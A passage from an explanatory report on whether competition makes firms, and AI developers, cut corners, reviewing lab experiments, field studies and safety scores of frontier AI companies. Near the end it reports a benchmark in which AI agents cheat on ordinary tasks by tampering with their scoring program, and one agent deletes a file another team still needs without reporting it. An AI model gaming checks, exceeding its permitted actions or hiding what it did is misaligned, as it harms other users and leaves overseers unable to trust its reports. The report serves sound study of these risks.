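Even a strong response would mostly remove entrants that are careless about everyday failures, and these may not be the ones that neglect catastrophic risks. Suppose half of all entrants are careful about everyday failures, and 80% of these are also careful about catastrophic risks, compared with 40% of the rest. If accidents eliminate half of the entrants that are careless about everyday failures, the share that is careful about catastrophic risks rises only from 60% to 67%. If the two kinds of care are unrelated, it doesn't rise at all.

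## Experiments and field studies of rivalry and corner-cutting

The effect of an extra rival is hard to isolate in real races, because races that attract many competitors usually differ from other races in several ways. In a laboratory, researchers can change only the number of rivals. Spadoni and Potters did this with 178 people, who competed for a prize in pairs or in groups of eight (*The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, *Games*, September 2018).

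### Two players or eight

Each player chose how many of their 100 closed boxes to open. One box contained a red chip, and the rest contained green chips, which helped the player win a prize of 1,000 points. But a player who found the red chip lost 50 points and all their green chips, so opening 40 boxes carried a 40% chance of that loss.

In some groups, the player with the most green chips won the prize. In others, each green chip worked like a lottery ticket. Every group stayed together for 20 rounds, and players never learned how many boxes the others had opened.

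| | Two players | Eight players |
|---|---|---|
| Most chips wins: average boxes opened | 37.7 | 51.0 |
| Most chips wins: Nash equilibrium | 44.9 | 61.0 |
| Lottery: average boxes opened | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| Lottery: Nash equilibrium | 25 | 38 |

When the person with the most chips won, people in groups of eight took much more risk than people in pairs (p = 0.006). In the lottery, group size made no detectable difference.

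Theory predicts that groups of eight will open more boxes than pairs in the lottery too. A careful player with one rival wins outright whenever that rival finds the red chip, but seven rivals will hardly ever all find theirs. Groups of eight came close to the prediction, but pairs opened 11 more boxes than they would in equilibrium, so there was no increase.

Spadoni and Potters assigned people to groups at random, so the jump from 37.7 to 51.0 is a response effect caused by having more rivals. But they stress that the jump required both a larger group and a decisive contest. If much of the outcome of the AI race depends on luck, the lottery is the closer comparison, and extra rivals may change behaviour less than most of the models predict.

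The eight-player results come from only 12 groups, six for each way of awarding the prize. The experiment also can't show whether the change appears with three players or only with eight, which matters for a field as small as frontier AI. The harm was also private, since the red chip hurt only the person who found it and helped everyone else in the group.

Competition doesn't always make people take more risk. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to play a risk-taking card game either with or without competition. Competition made people more physiologically aroused, but on average it did not change how much risk they took.

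### An AI race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a game much closer to the AI race. They adapted it from the model in *To regulate or not*, and 340 people completed it online, in pairs. Each person played a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round, under these rules:

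- Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points in that round, whatever the rival does.
- From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last.
- The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two share the prize if they are level.
- A company that wins or ties may then have a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

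The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, but found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand through a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour. Players did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum was only 10%, a version the researchers added after seeing the first results.

The missing difference makes sense because a little carelessness was enough to win. In a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If the maximum risk is 90% and one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and their expected earnings rise to about 99 points. With a maximum of 60%, they rise to about 103, so the incentive to choose Unsafe is nearly the same.

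Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rival. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a statistical model that allows some pairs to be more careless overall than others, this ratio is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

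The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, being further ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. A losing player also has a reason other than fear to be careless. Under the rules, only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra points from Unsafe development without risk.

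Each participant in the experiment in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had exactly one rival, so the results can't show the effect of adding more rivals. They provide tentative evidence that participants respond to a rival's behaviour. They also show selection, since winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This difference follows largely from the rules, which make Unsafe development faster and let setbacks happen only after the race is over.

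### Language models in larger races

Pham and colleagues also ran the game on language models and extended it to as many as five companies. In the larger races, every company in a race used the same model, one of two small ones from OpenAI. The table gives the share of decisions that were Unsafe:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
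| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more careless as the number of companies grew. Pham and colleagues don't attribute these figures to the added rivals, because other things also changed. For example, when every company chooses Safe, each gains a third of a point per round in a race of three, gains nothing in a race of four, and loses a fifth of a point in a race of five. The prompts also became longer. Each combination of model, risk level and number of companies had only ten races.

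The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the number of companies. In seven models, replacing the most cautious description of a company's executive with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Even without such descriptions, models varied widely in two-company races. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, and people 56%.

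It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model that loses track of who is ahead can't respond sensibly to its position.

Games like these are a good way to test whether people react to rivals under known rules. They are a poor guide to how strongly an AI company would react, because the researchers decide how much speed a player gains by being careless, and nobody outside the game gets hurt. Studies of real competition avoid both problems, but researchers then have to separate the effect of rivals from everything else that varies.

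### Speed and quality in structural biology

The most thorough of these studies, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein 2025), examines scientists who work out the shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The study uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. A hurried structure usually gets a worse score, and the scientists who deposit it can't hide that.

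Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from. They call this prediction the structure's potential. They then compared structures near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) with structures near the bottom (the 10th):

- High-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams, at roughly 10% instead of 6%.
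- Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, after an average of 1.8 years for low-potential structures.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The drop in quality could occur because less careful scientists choose the most prestigious projects. Hill and Stein checked this by comparing projects led by the same scientist. The gap in quality shrank from 0.7 to about 0.5 standard deviations, so most of it is a response effect, in which the same scientists work less carefully on projects that promise more credit. The rest may come from differences between scientists.

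Important proteins might also be harder to work on. To allow for this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that were tasked with mapping as many proteins as possible and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. In these groups, quality also fell as a protein's potential rose, but less steeply. If difficulty explains all of that decline, competition accounts for a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations among the other scientists. Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative because the public groups may have felt some competition too.

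One of Hill and Stein's results fits their theory less well. Structures that turned out to be the subject of a race were finished about five months sooner than others, but they were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the threat of a rival, which they can only guess at, and that the record of actual races is a noisy measure of that threat. This is reasonable, since their theory concerns teams that can't see one another's progress. But it means that the evidence on quality comes mainly from the effect of larger prizes, which attract more rivals, and not from counting rivals.

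Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied only how likely a rival was. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was very unlikely. Biologists told to expect a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score on an index of quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower.

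The scientists therefore planned to save a lot of time while skipping few checks. They may have expected to work longer hours or drop less important parts of the project. People may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip checks. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, expected competition shortened projects in every field and reduced the quality index in nearly all of them.

Scientists hurry even though losing such a race is not a disaster. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, though the winners got more attention. A race can therefore lower quality without being winner-take-all. AI companies' products are interchangeable, which suggests that their race isn't winner-take-all either, but this is less reassuring if such races can still lower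 quality.

Other teams eventually deposited better versions of many rushed structures, which closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to competition. Improving a structure usually means repeating the experiment, at an estimated $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. If a rushed AI system caused a catastrophe, there would be no such opportunity for repair.

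### Rivals close behind

Sport provides evidence about how the closeness of rivals affects risk-taking. In biathlon, athletes ski several laps and stop between them to shoot at five targets, with a 150-metre penalty lap for each miss. Skiing hard just before shooting saves a few seconds but makes aiming harder. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, studied 130 World Cup races and found that athletes who skied the last stretch before the final shooting one standard deviation faster missed about 6% more shots.

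Athletes skied this stretch faster when more rivals were within a short time of them, and when the nearest rivals were closer. The study does not measure the effect of a larger field, because each type of race has a set number of starters (30 or 60). The researchers also surveyed the athletes about their attitudes to risk, and controlling for their answers did not change the main results. This suggests that athletes were responding to the rivals near them, and that the pattern didn't come from naturally bold athletes bunching together.

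Research on stock-car racing found a similar result, with more dangerous mistakes. In *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* (2007), Bothner, Kang and Stuart analysed crashes in NASCAR's top series from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when other drivers were close behind them in the season's standings. The threat of losing a place had a stronger effect than the chance of gaining one.

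This study also measures the effect of closer rivals, not of a larger field. The data follow the same drivers from race to race, so the extra crashes probably reflect how drivers respond to close rivals. But drivers with similar records may also race near each other on the track, where collisions are more likely even if nobody takes extra risks. Unlike a missed shot, a crash can injure other people, but that danger evidently did not stop drivers from racing harder.

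Both results fit the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, in which the danger comes from close rivals. The NASCAR crashes also suggest that a company may take more risks to protect its position than to improve it.

### Garages and rating agencies

In some markets, customers want the supplier to be lax. New York State requires drivers to have their cars tested for harmful emissions at private garages. Drivers want to pass, while the public, which breathes the exhaust, would prefer an honest result. Garages can't easily compete on price because the state restricts what they may charge.

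In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages tended to be lenient to attract business.

This study measures the effect of having more rivals, and it points to both response and selection. Established garages respond when they relax their standards under pressure. Selection occurs when drivers leave a strict garage for a lenient one, or when a lenient newcomer takes a share of the tests. The researchers did not choose where garages opened, so busy areas could differ in other ways. But garages lose customers after failed tests, which shows directly why a garage would be lenient.

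Of the cases here, the garage case is the most like AI in who bears the harm, because pollution mostly affects people other than the garage's owner and customers. The resemblance depends on what AI customers want. A business that buys a model to handle its accounts wants it to be reliable, but a customer who wants a model that refuses fewer requests may reward a company for removing safeguards.

Credit ratings involve a similar conflict. Companies pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay their bonds, and they want high ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch became a serious competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries and years in which Fitch had a larger market share with those in which it had a smaller one.

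Where Fitch had a larger market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were worse at predicting which companies would default. Because these ratings came from the two established agencies and not from Fitch, the result indicates that existing competitors changed their behavior in response to a stronger third rival, not that competition selected for a less cautious agency.

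Bae, Kang and Wang disputed the finding in a 2015 re-examination. They argued that Fitch did more business in industries that would have had higher ratings anyway, and that the link between its market share and the ratings disappears after controlling for lasting differences between industries. The ratings case is therefore weaker evidence than the emissions tests, though both involve the same motive.

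### Drug companies that did not race

Rivals in research don't always react to one another. Hill and Stein note that few researchers have studied innovation races with data, and they name Cockburn and Henderson's *Racing to Invest?* (1994) as one exception. The pair obtained internal records from ten large drug companies that showed how much each spent on individual research programmes. In a race, a company should change its spending when its rivals change theirs.

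They found little sign of this. Companies' spending levels were only weakly correlated once the analysis accounted for new scientific opportunities open to all of them. A company's own history and expertise explained more of what it did. Its research was also more productive when its rivals' research went well, probably because companies learned from one another's results.

The study measures rivals' spending, not their number or closeness, and finds little response to it. It does not examine selection, and because it covers investment rather than caution, it can't show whether the companies cut corners. Still, its result is a reason not to assume that every field with valuable patents and several strong companies is a race.

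Drug research differs from AI in ways that could explain the result. Several companies can make money from different drugs for the same illness. Regulators also require trials before anyone can sell a drug, which limits how much time a company can save by being careless. AI companies also learn from one another and sell competing products at the same time, but they can release a new model much faster than a drug company can release a new drug.

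### Does competition make banks riskier?

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risk. Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) gave the standard case that it does. A bank protected from competition can expect years of good profits, which it would lose if it failed. When American states and the federal government allowed more competition, those future profits shrank, and banks had less to lose by gambling. Deposit insurance made this worse, because insured depositors had little reason to avoid a reckless bank.

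Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid less interest on large deposits that insurance did not fully cover, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. Keeley measured market power rather than the number of rivals, and interpreted the greater risk at banks with less market power as a response to lower expected profits. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues relies on the same reasoning, with firms taking more risk when being in the race is worth less to them.

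Boyd and De Nicolo reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). They pointed out that borrowers also choose how much risk to take. When there are few banks, loans are expensive, and a business that pays high interest needs a riskier project to make a profit. In their theory, more banks make loans cheaper, so borrowers choose safer projects and banks are less likely to fail.

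Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) that although cheaper loans make default less likely, they also reduce the income from borrowers who repay, which banks use to cover their losses. For example, suppose a bank gets all its money from depositors, pays them 2% interest and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. If it charges 8%, it can survive defaults on 5.6% of its loans. If competition lowers the rate to 5%, it can survive only 2.9%. Even if the usual default rate falls from 3% to 2% at the same time, the bank's margin for a bad year shrinks from 2.6 percentage points to 0.9.

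In their model, adding banks can therefore first reduce the risk of failure and later increase it, because the effect of safer borrowers is larger when there are few banks and the loss of income is larger when there are many. Both this paper and Boyd and De Nicolo's are theoretical, so they show that Keeley's result need not hold everywhere, but they don't show that Keeley misread the data. All three papers concern how banks respond to competition, and none examines whether reckless banks push out careful ones.

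Boyd and De Nicolo's argument has no obvious counterpart in AI, because there is little reason to think customers use a model more safely when it costs less. The loss of income is easier to imagine in AI, since a company whose rivals have forced its prices down has less money to cover its expenses while it delays a release for more testing.

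## What winners and survivors look like in startups and R&D

Accounts of successful companies often include a big gamble that paid off, which makes boldness look like a cause of success. That impression may come from survivorship bias. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argues that this bias misleads managers, who learn by watching other organisations but can only watch the survivors. Books and the business press focus on the most successful of them. A risky practice that makes no difference to average performance can then appear to improve it.

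A risky practice can look good even when it lowers average performance. Suppose 1,000 companies follow a cautious strategy and 1,000 follow a bold one. Returns follow a bell curve in both groups. The cautious companies earn 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the bold companies earn 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Any company that loses more than 10% closes.

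| | Cautious companies | Bold companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, all companies | 10% | 5% |
| Companies that close | 23 | 227 |
| Average return, survivors only | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Places among the 100 highest returns | 13 | 87 |

The bold strategy in this example earns half as much as the alternative, but somebody who saw only the survivors would conclude that it earns more. Bold companies make up 87% of the top 100, 44% of all survivors, and 91% of the companies that closed. The winners are therefore bolder than the typical survivor but no bolder than the failures.

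Missing failures make risky decisions look profitable, while hindsight makes the winners' decisions look less risky than they were. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) quotes Denrell as saying that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. To find out whether winners were reckless, researchers therefore need a measure of recklessness from before anyone knew the outcome.

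These mistakes matter more when companies copy the leader. In *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress*, Denrell and Fang simulated 100 firms that each make 100 choices, each with ten options, only one of them right. A firm that trails the leader sometimes copies one of its choices. If the leader has 25 choices right and the follower has ten, copying one choice raises the follower's number of right choices by 0.15 on average, so copying makes sense even though three quarters of the leader's choices are wrong.

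If one firm starts far ahead, the others gradually adopt its mistakes as well as its strengths, and good practices found only at weaker firms disappear. If the firms start close together, the lead keeps changing, so they copy from a wider range of firms and the industry makes more progress. If the leading AI company had a careless habit, it could spread in the same way, even if it had nothing to do with the company's success. In many of the race models, close competition encourages firms to cut corners, but in this model it makes them less likely to all copy the same mistake.

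### Companies that came first

Leaving out failed companies can greatly change the results of research on market pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product. Earlier studies found that pioneers kept a market share of about 30%. Much of this evidence came from a database of surviving businesses, whose managers reported whether the business had been "one of the pioneers". Managers of 52% of the businesses said it had.

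Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, identified the pioneer in 36 product categories using books and articles, many written when the products were new. In these sources they often found companies that people had since forgotten. For example, about 30 manufacturers were already in the copying machine business when Xerox, which many people think of as the pioneer, arrived in 1959. Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as a failure if its brand had left the market.

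| | Failed | Average market share | Still the market leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers in the earlier data | Left out | About 30% | Almost half |
| Surviving pioneers | Left out | 19% | 21% |
| All pioneers | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leaders | 8% | 28% | More than half |

Counting the failures lowers the pioneers' average market share from 19% to 10%. The other 11 percentage points of the difference from earlier studies probably come partly from companies that wrongly described themselves as pioneers. The true failure rate could be higher than 47%, because Golder and Tellis deliberately included some categories with famous pioneers or long-lasting leaders.

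The early leaders in the last row had the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. They entered 13 years after the pioneers on average and did much better. But the comparison is unfair to pioneers, because a company counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. Many other late entrants presumably failed before becoming leaders. The figures show that being first often isn't enough, but they don't show that a company should wait.

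Later research is also mixed. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* found that pioneers gain an advantage with customers, but that their higher costs outweigh it and make them less profitable in the long run. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation on industrial markets, found that pioneers survived more often than early followers when the product improved on an existing one, but not when it was really new.

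If the first company to enter a market often loses its lead, a company gains less by skipping safety work to get there sooner. However, the pioneers in Golder and Tellis's post-war categories typically led for five years before another company overtook them. That is a short time in the dishwasher market, where a later company can still sell a better machine, but it could be long enough to settle an AI race if the leader can use its system to build the next one or to stop others from catching up.

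### Who decides to compete

If bolder people are more likely to enter a competition, the average entrant will be bolder than the general population even before anyone wins or fails. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) tested in a laboratory whether overconfidence leads too many people to enter a market.

Each participant started a round with $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. Those who ranked high enough shared $50, and every other entrant lost the $10. With room for four, the entrants as a group would break even if nine entered, because the four winners would gain $50 and the five losers would lose $50. If more than nine entered, the group would lose money.

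Chance determined the ranking in half the rounds, and performance on puzzles or a quiz about sport and current events determined it in the rest. Nobody learned their rank until the end. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Participants also forecast how many others would enter, and these forecasts indicated that most of the extra entry came from overconfidence rather than from underestimating the number of entrants.

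Entry was highest among people who had volunteered after reading that their earnings would depend on skill. They seem to have overlooked that the other volunteers also thought themselves good at quizzes. A company that joins a dangerous race because it expects to be safer than its rivals could make a similar mistake if those rivals joined for the same reason.

However, the finding has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of extra entry when skill mattered. Volunteers who knew about the skill test entered less often than other participants, the opposite of the original result. The women among them did worse on the quiz than the men and sensibly entered less. In a second experiment, which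 used addition problems, neither skill-based ranking nor volunteering made a difference.

Grieco and Hogarth offer another explanation for crowded markets, supported by their own experiment. They argue that people prefer uncertain gambles in areas where they feel competent, which can lead to excess entry without any overconfidence. So these experiments don't establish that competitive markets mainly attract people who overrate themselves. They also measure confidence about beating others, and someone can be overconfident about that but realistic about a technology's dangers.

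### Bold founders in Norway

Better evidence on boldness comes from Norwegian records that cover every new incorporated company from its first year, so failures can't drop out of the sample. In *Risk Tolerance and Entrepreneurship* (2013 working paper), Hvide and Panos used these records to follow 397,019 men, of whom 6,307 started a company between 2000 and 2007 and owned most of it. They treated owning shares in the late 1990s, before any of these companies existed, as a sign of boldness.

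About 17% of the men had owned shares. Of these, 2.88% later started a company, compared with 1.32% of the others. Shareholders were richer and better educated, which explains part of the gap. After allowing for such differences, Hvide and Panos found shareholders about 50% more likely to start a company. Men with large debts relative to their income were also more likely to start one.

In the published version (2014), the bold founders' companies had about 25% lower sales and about 15% lower return on assets. In the working paper, their chance of surviving four years was 2.55 percentage points (about 4%) lower.

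Hvide and Panos explain this by arguing that bold people are willing to start companies based on weaker ideas. Suppose a salaried job pays 50, and people's business ideas have expected incomes spread evenly between 40 and 100. A bold person wants an extra 5 to take the risk of starting a company, and a cautious person wants an extra 20. The bold person therefore starts a company if the idea's expected income is above 55, and the cautious person only if it is above 70. Bold people then start companies 50% more often, but their companies have an average expected income of 77.5, compared with 85 for those of cautious founders.

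In this example, every idea worth more than 70 becomes a company, whoever has it. The extra companies that bold people start are all weaker, so boldness adds companies to the market without helping the best ideas win.

The Norwegian figures also allow a rough comparison between survivors and failures. Shareholders were 17% of the men but about 31% of the founders. Given the survival difference Hvide and Panos found, shareholders would make up about 30% of founders whose companies lasted four years and 32% of those whose companies didn't. Successful founders in this sample are much bolder than men in general but slightly less bold than failed founders, so nearly all the selection for boldness happens when people decide whether to start a company.

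This differs from the example of 2,000 companies, where bold companies dominated the top places because their returns varied twice as much. In Norway, the returns of bold founders' companies varied only about 5% more than those of other companies in the same industry. With so little extra variation, a lower average is a handicap even near the top. The sample is mostly small businesses, though, and Hvide and Panos excluded finance and real estate. A company that stakes everything on one huge training run could have a much wider range of possible results.

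Owning shares is an imperfect sign of boldness, since it also reflects wealth and knowledge of business. Hvide and Panos tried several measures of wealth and accounted for how often investors traded, a sign of overconfidence, but the main result didn't change. They also found that men whose cars had more powerful engines for their size, which may reflect a taste for thrills, were more likely to start a company, but this didn't explain the effect of owning shares.

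### Rule-breakers who did well

Willingness to break rules is closer to the carelessness people fear in an AI developer than willingness to buy shares is. In *Smart and Illicit*, Levine and Rubinstein (2016) studied rule-breaking with an American survey that has followed 12,686 people since 1979, when they were 15 to 22 years old. In 1980 the participants answered questions about shoplifting, fighting, drug use, robbery and other offences, and about whether they had been in trouble with the police. Levine and Rubinstein combined 20 of the answers into an index of illicit activity.

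They then compared employees with two groups of self-employed people. The first group, used as the measure of entrepreneurship, owned incorporated businesses, which are legally separate from their owners. The second group was other self-employed people, including many carpenters and truck drivers who worked alone.

The incorporated owners had broken more rules in their youth than employees had, scoring an average of 0.2 standard deviations higher on the index. They were twice as likely to report having taken something by force, and almost 40% more likely to report that the police had stopped them. They also did better on an aptitude test. The combination of ability and rule-breaking mattered most. For somebody at the 75th percentile of ability and a quarter of a standard deviation above average in rule-breaking, the combination by itself raised the odds of owning an incorporated business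 by 6.6%.

Among white men who worked full time, yearly earnings rose by 29% of an average employee's pay when they became incorporated owners, partly because they worked longer hours. Their hourly earnings rose by 18%. The increase was larger for those who had high ability and had broken rules when young. Among other self-employed people, the same combination was associated with lower earnings, so rule-breaking wasn't an advantage in business generally.

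This need not conflict with the Norwegian result that bold founders do worse, because the two studies measure different traits. A person can break rules without having a taste for gambles, and the reverse is common too. Levine and Rubinstein found only a weak link between the index of illicit activity and answers to a later survey question about financial risk, after controlling for other traits.

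Hvide and Panos compared founders' companies with one another, while Levine and Rubinstein mainly compared people's earnings as owners with their earnings as employees. The American survey that Levine and Rubinstein used followed people rather than companies, so owners whose businesses closed stayed in the sample. Owners who went back to a salaried job earned about as much as they had before becoming owners, which suggests that failure did little lasting damage to their pay.

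The study provides some evidence that people who disregarded rules when young are more common among successful business owners. It doesn't show that rule-breaking made them successful. Levine and Rubinstein stress that people choose whether to start a business, so the figures don't show what would happen if people were assigned to become owners at random. The index also mixes offences that hurt others, such as assault, with drug use and gambling, and it measures teenagers' behaviour decades before many of them ran a company. Most of the companies were tiny, with a median of two employees at the start.

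### What more competitors do to effort and results

The studies of founders describe who competes but not what happens as the number of competitors grows. Innovation contests provide evidence on that, because every competitor works on the same problem and the organiser records the failures as well as the winner. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, where programmers compete to solve problems.

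In a study of programming contests, extra competitors had two opposite effects. Each competitor had less reason to work hard because the chance of winning was smaller, but with more people trying, somebody was more likely to find an exceptionally good solution. The loss of effort mattered more when the problem was fairly predictable, and the extra attempts mattered more when nobody knew which approach would work. An earlier version of the study, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, notes that programmers were assigned to contests, which makes it less likely that the best ones chose the contests with the fewest rivals.

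Whether adding competitors improves the winning solution depends on how much the solutions vary. Suppose that going from five competitors to ten makes everybody's solution 2 points worse on average. The best of ten draws is about 0.38 standard deviations higher than the best of five, so the winning solution improves if the standard deviation is more than about 5.3 points and gets worse if it is less.

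With a standard deviation of 10 points, doubling the field changes the results as follows:

| | Change in quality |
|---|---|
| Best solution | 1.8 points better |
| Average solution | 2 points worse |
| Worst solution | 5.8 points worse |

A company that runs a software contest gains from a larger field because it uses only the best solution. If every AI developer releases its system, society is also exposed to the worst one, which gets worse as the field grows because everyone tries less hard and there are more chances of a very bad result. If the score measured safety, doubling the field could give society both its safest system yet and its most dangerous one.

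TopCoder scores measure how well the software solves the problem, so the comparison with safety is only an analogy. A programmer who expects to lose can simply work less, but an AI company in a crowded field may work harder on speed while doing less safety work. Patent-race models differ on whether extra rivals make each firm spend more or less, and TopCoder programmers behave like firms in the models where they spend less.

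### Risking money and risking other people

Shares and debts measure people's willingness to risk their own money, not other people's safety. The available evidence suggests that the two are only loosely related. Levine and Rubinstein's index of illicit activity had little relation to financial risk aversion. In the online AI race experiment, people's attitudes to gambles didn't predict who would choose unsafe development. Neither result measures how a real company treats the public, but both are reasons not to assume that people who take financial risks are careless about others' safety.

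Even if financial boldness were moderately correlated with carelessness about others, we could infer little from it about the winner's caution. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and founders are half a standard deviation bolder with money than other people. Founders would then be a tenth of a standard deviation more careless about others on average. If the standard deviation of risk is 0.1, as in the earlier model of a race with fixed caution, a founder's system would be one percentage point more likely to be unsafe.

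Financial boldness can still endanger others indirectly. A company with large debts may run out of money if it delays a product for more tests. The Norwegian data suggest that this effect was small when companies started, since a founder with twice the personal debt relative to income would have a company with only about 2% more debt relative to its size. Incorporation also limits what the owners can lose. If an accident costs more than the company is worth, the victims bear the rest, so even an owner who is careful with money has less reason to prevent it.

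A direct test would record each company's safety practices when it starts and then follow every company, including those that close. The Norwegian records already track companies' finances this way. Researchers who linked such records to workplace injuries, product recalls or fines could see whether companies that endanger others are more common among the survivors than among the failures.

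## What the record of frontier AI companies shows

There are too few frontier AI companies for a study like the Norwegian one, which followed thousands of founders. But outsiders now score the companies' model performance and some of their safety practices. If the race favored less cautious companies, the companies with the best models should tend to have the worst safety scores.

### Performance and caution side by side

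Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models in both the Epoch Capabilities Index and the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), where Gemini 4 Neon comes third.

Caution is harder to score. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

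The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, measures how the models themselves behave. One of its tests gives AI agents 25 ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

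| Company and model | Model performance, November 2026 | Safety Index, July 2026 | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Top two | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Top two | C (2.28) | 0.8% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | Third | C (2.01) | 8.0% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI), Grok 4.7 | Below third | F (0.65) | 50.9% |

The companies with the best models also have the best safety scores. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47 on the Safety Index, compared with 1.27 for all nine companies.

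Model performance differs from capability in the sense used so far because it includes any speed that a company gained by skipping safety work, which makes it a suitable measure for this test. If carelessness were a major source of speed, and able companies were no more careful than others, high performance should go with poor safety scores, but in the table it goes with good ones.

Four companies are weak evidence, though. With Anthropic and OpenAI counted as tied, Google would come third and xAI last on the cheating test one time in 12 even if performance and cheating were unrelated.

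Success may also lead to caution, rather than caution to success, because successful companies have more money for safety work. Money can't be the whole explanation, since Google and Meta had large profits long before the AI boom and both score lower than Anthropic. But being ahead can also give a company room to be careful, as it does in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, where competition still makes the race dangerous. So the table is evidence against the claim that the least careful company wins, but it doesn't show that competition is harmless.

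### What the scores leave out

The Safety Index partly measures openness. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and they took the top five places. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has difficulty distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, months before the models in the table came out.

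The leaders' absolute advantage is smallest in existential safety, where the danger is greatest. This part of the index covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google got a D, and the other six companies failed. The experts therefore considered even the leaders badly prepared for catastrophic risk.

The cheating test has other weaknesses. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the top three companies is less certain than the gap between them and xAI. Google's models alone range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a fixed level of caution at each company can't explain the results. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models are among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they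 read.

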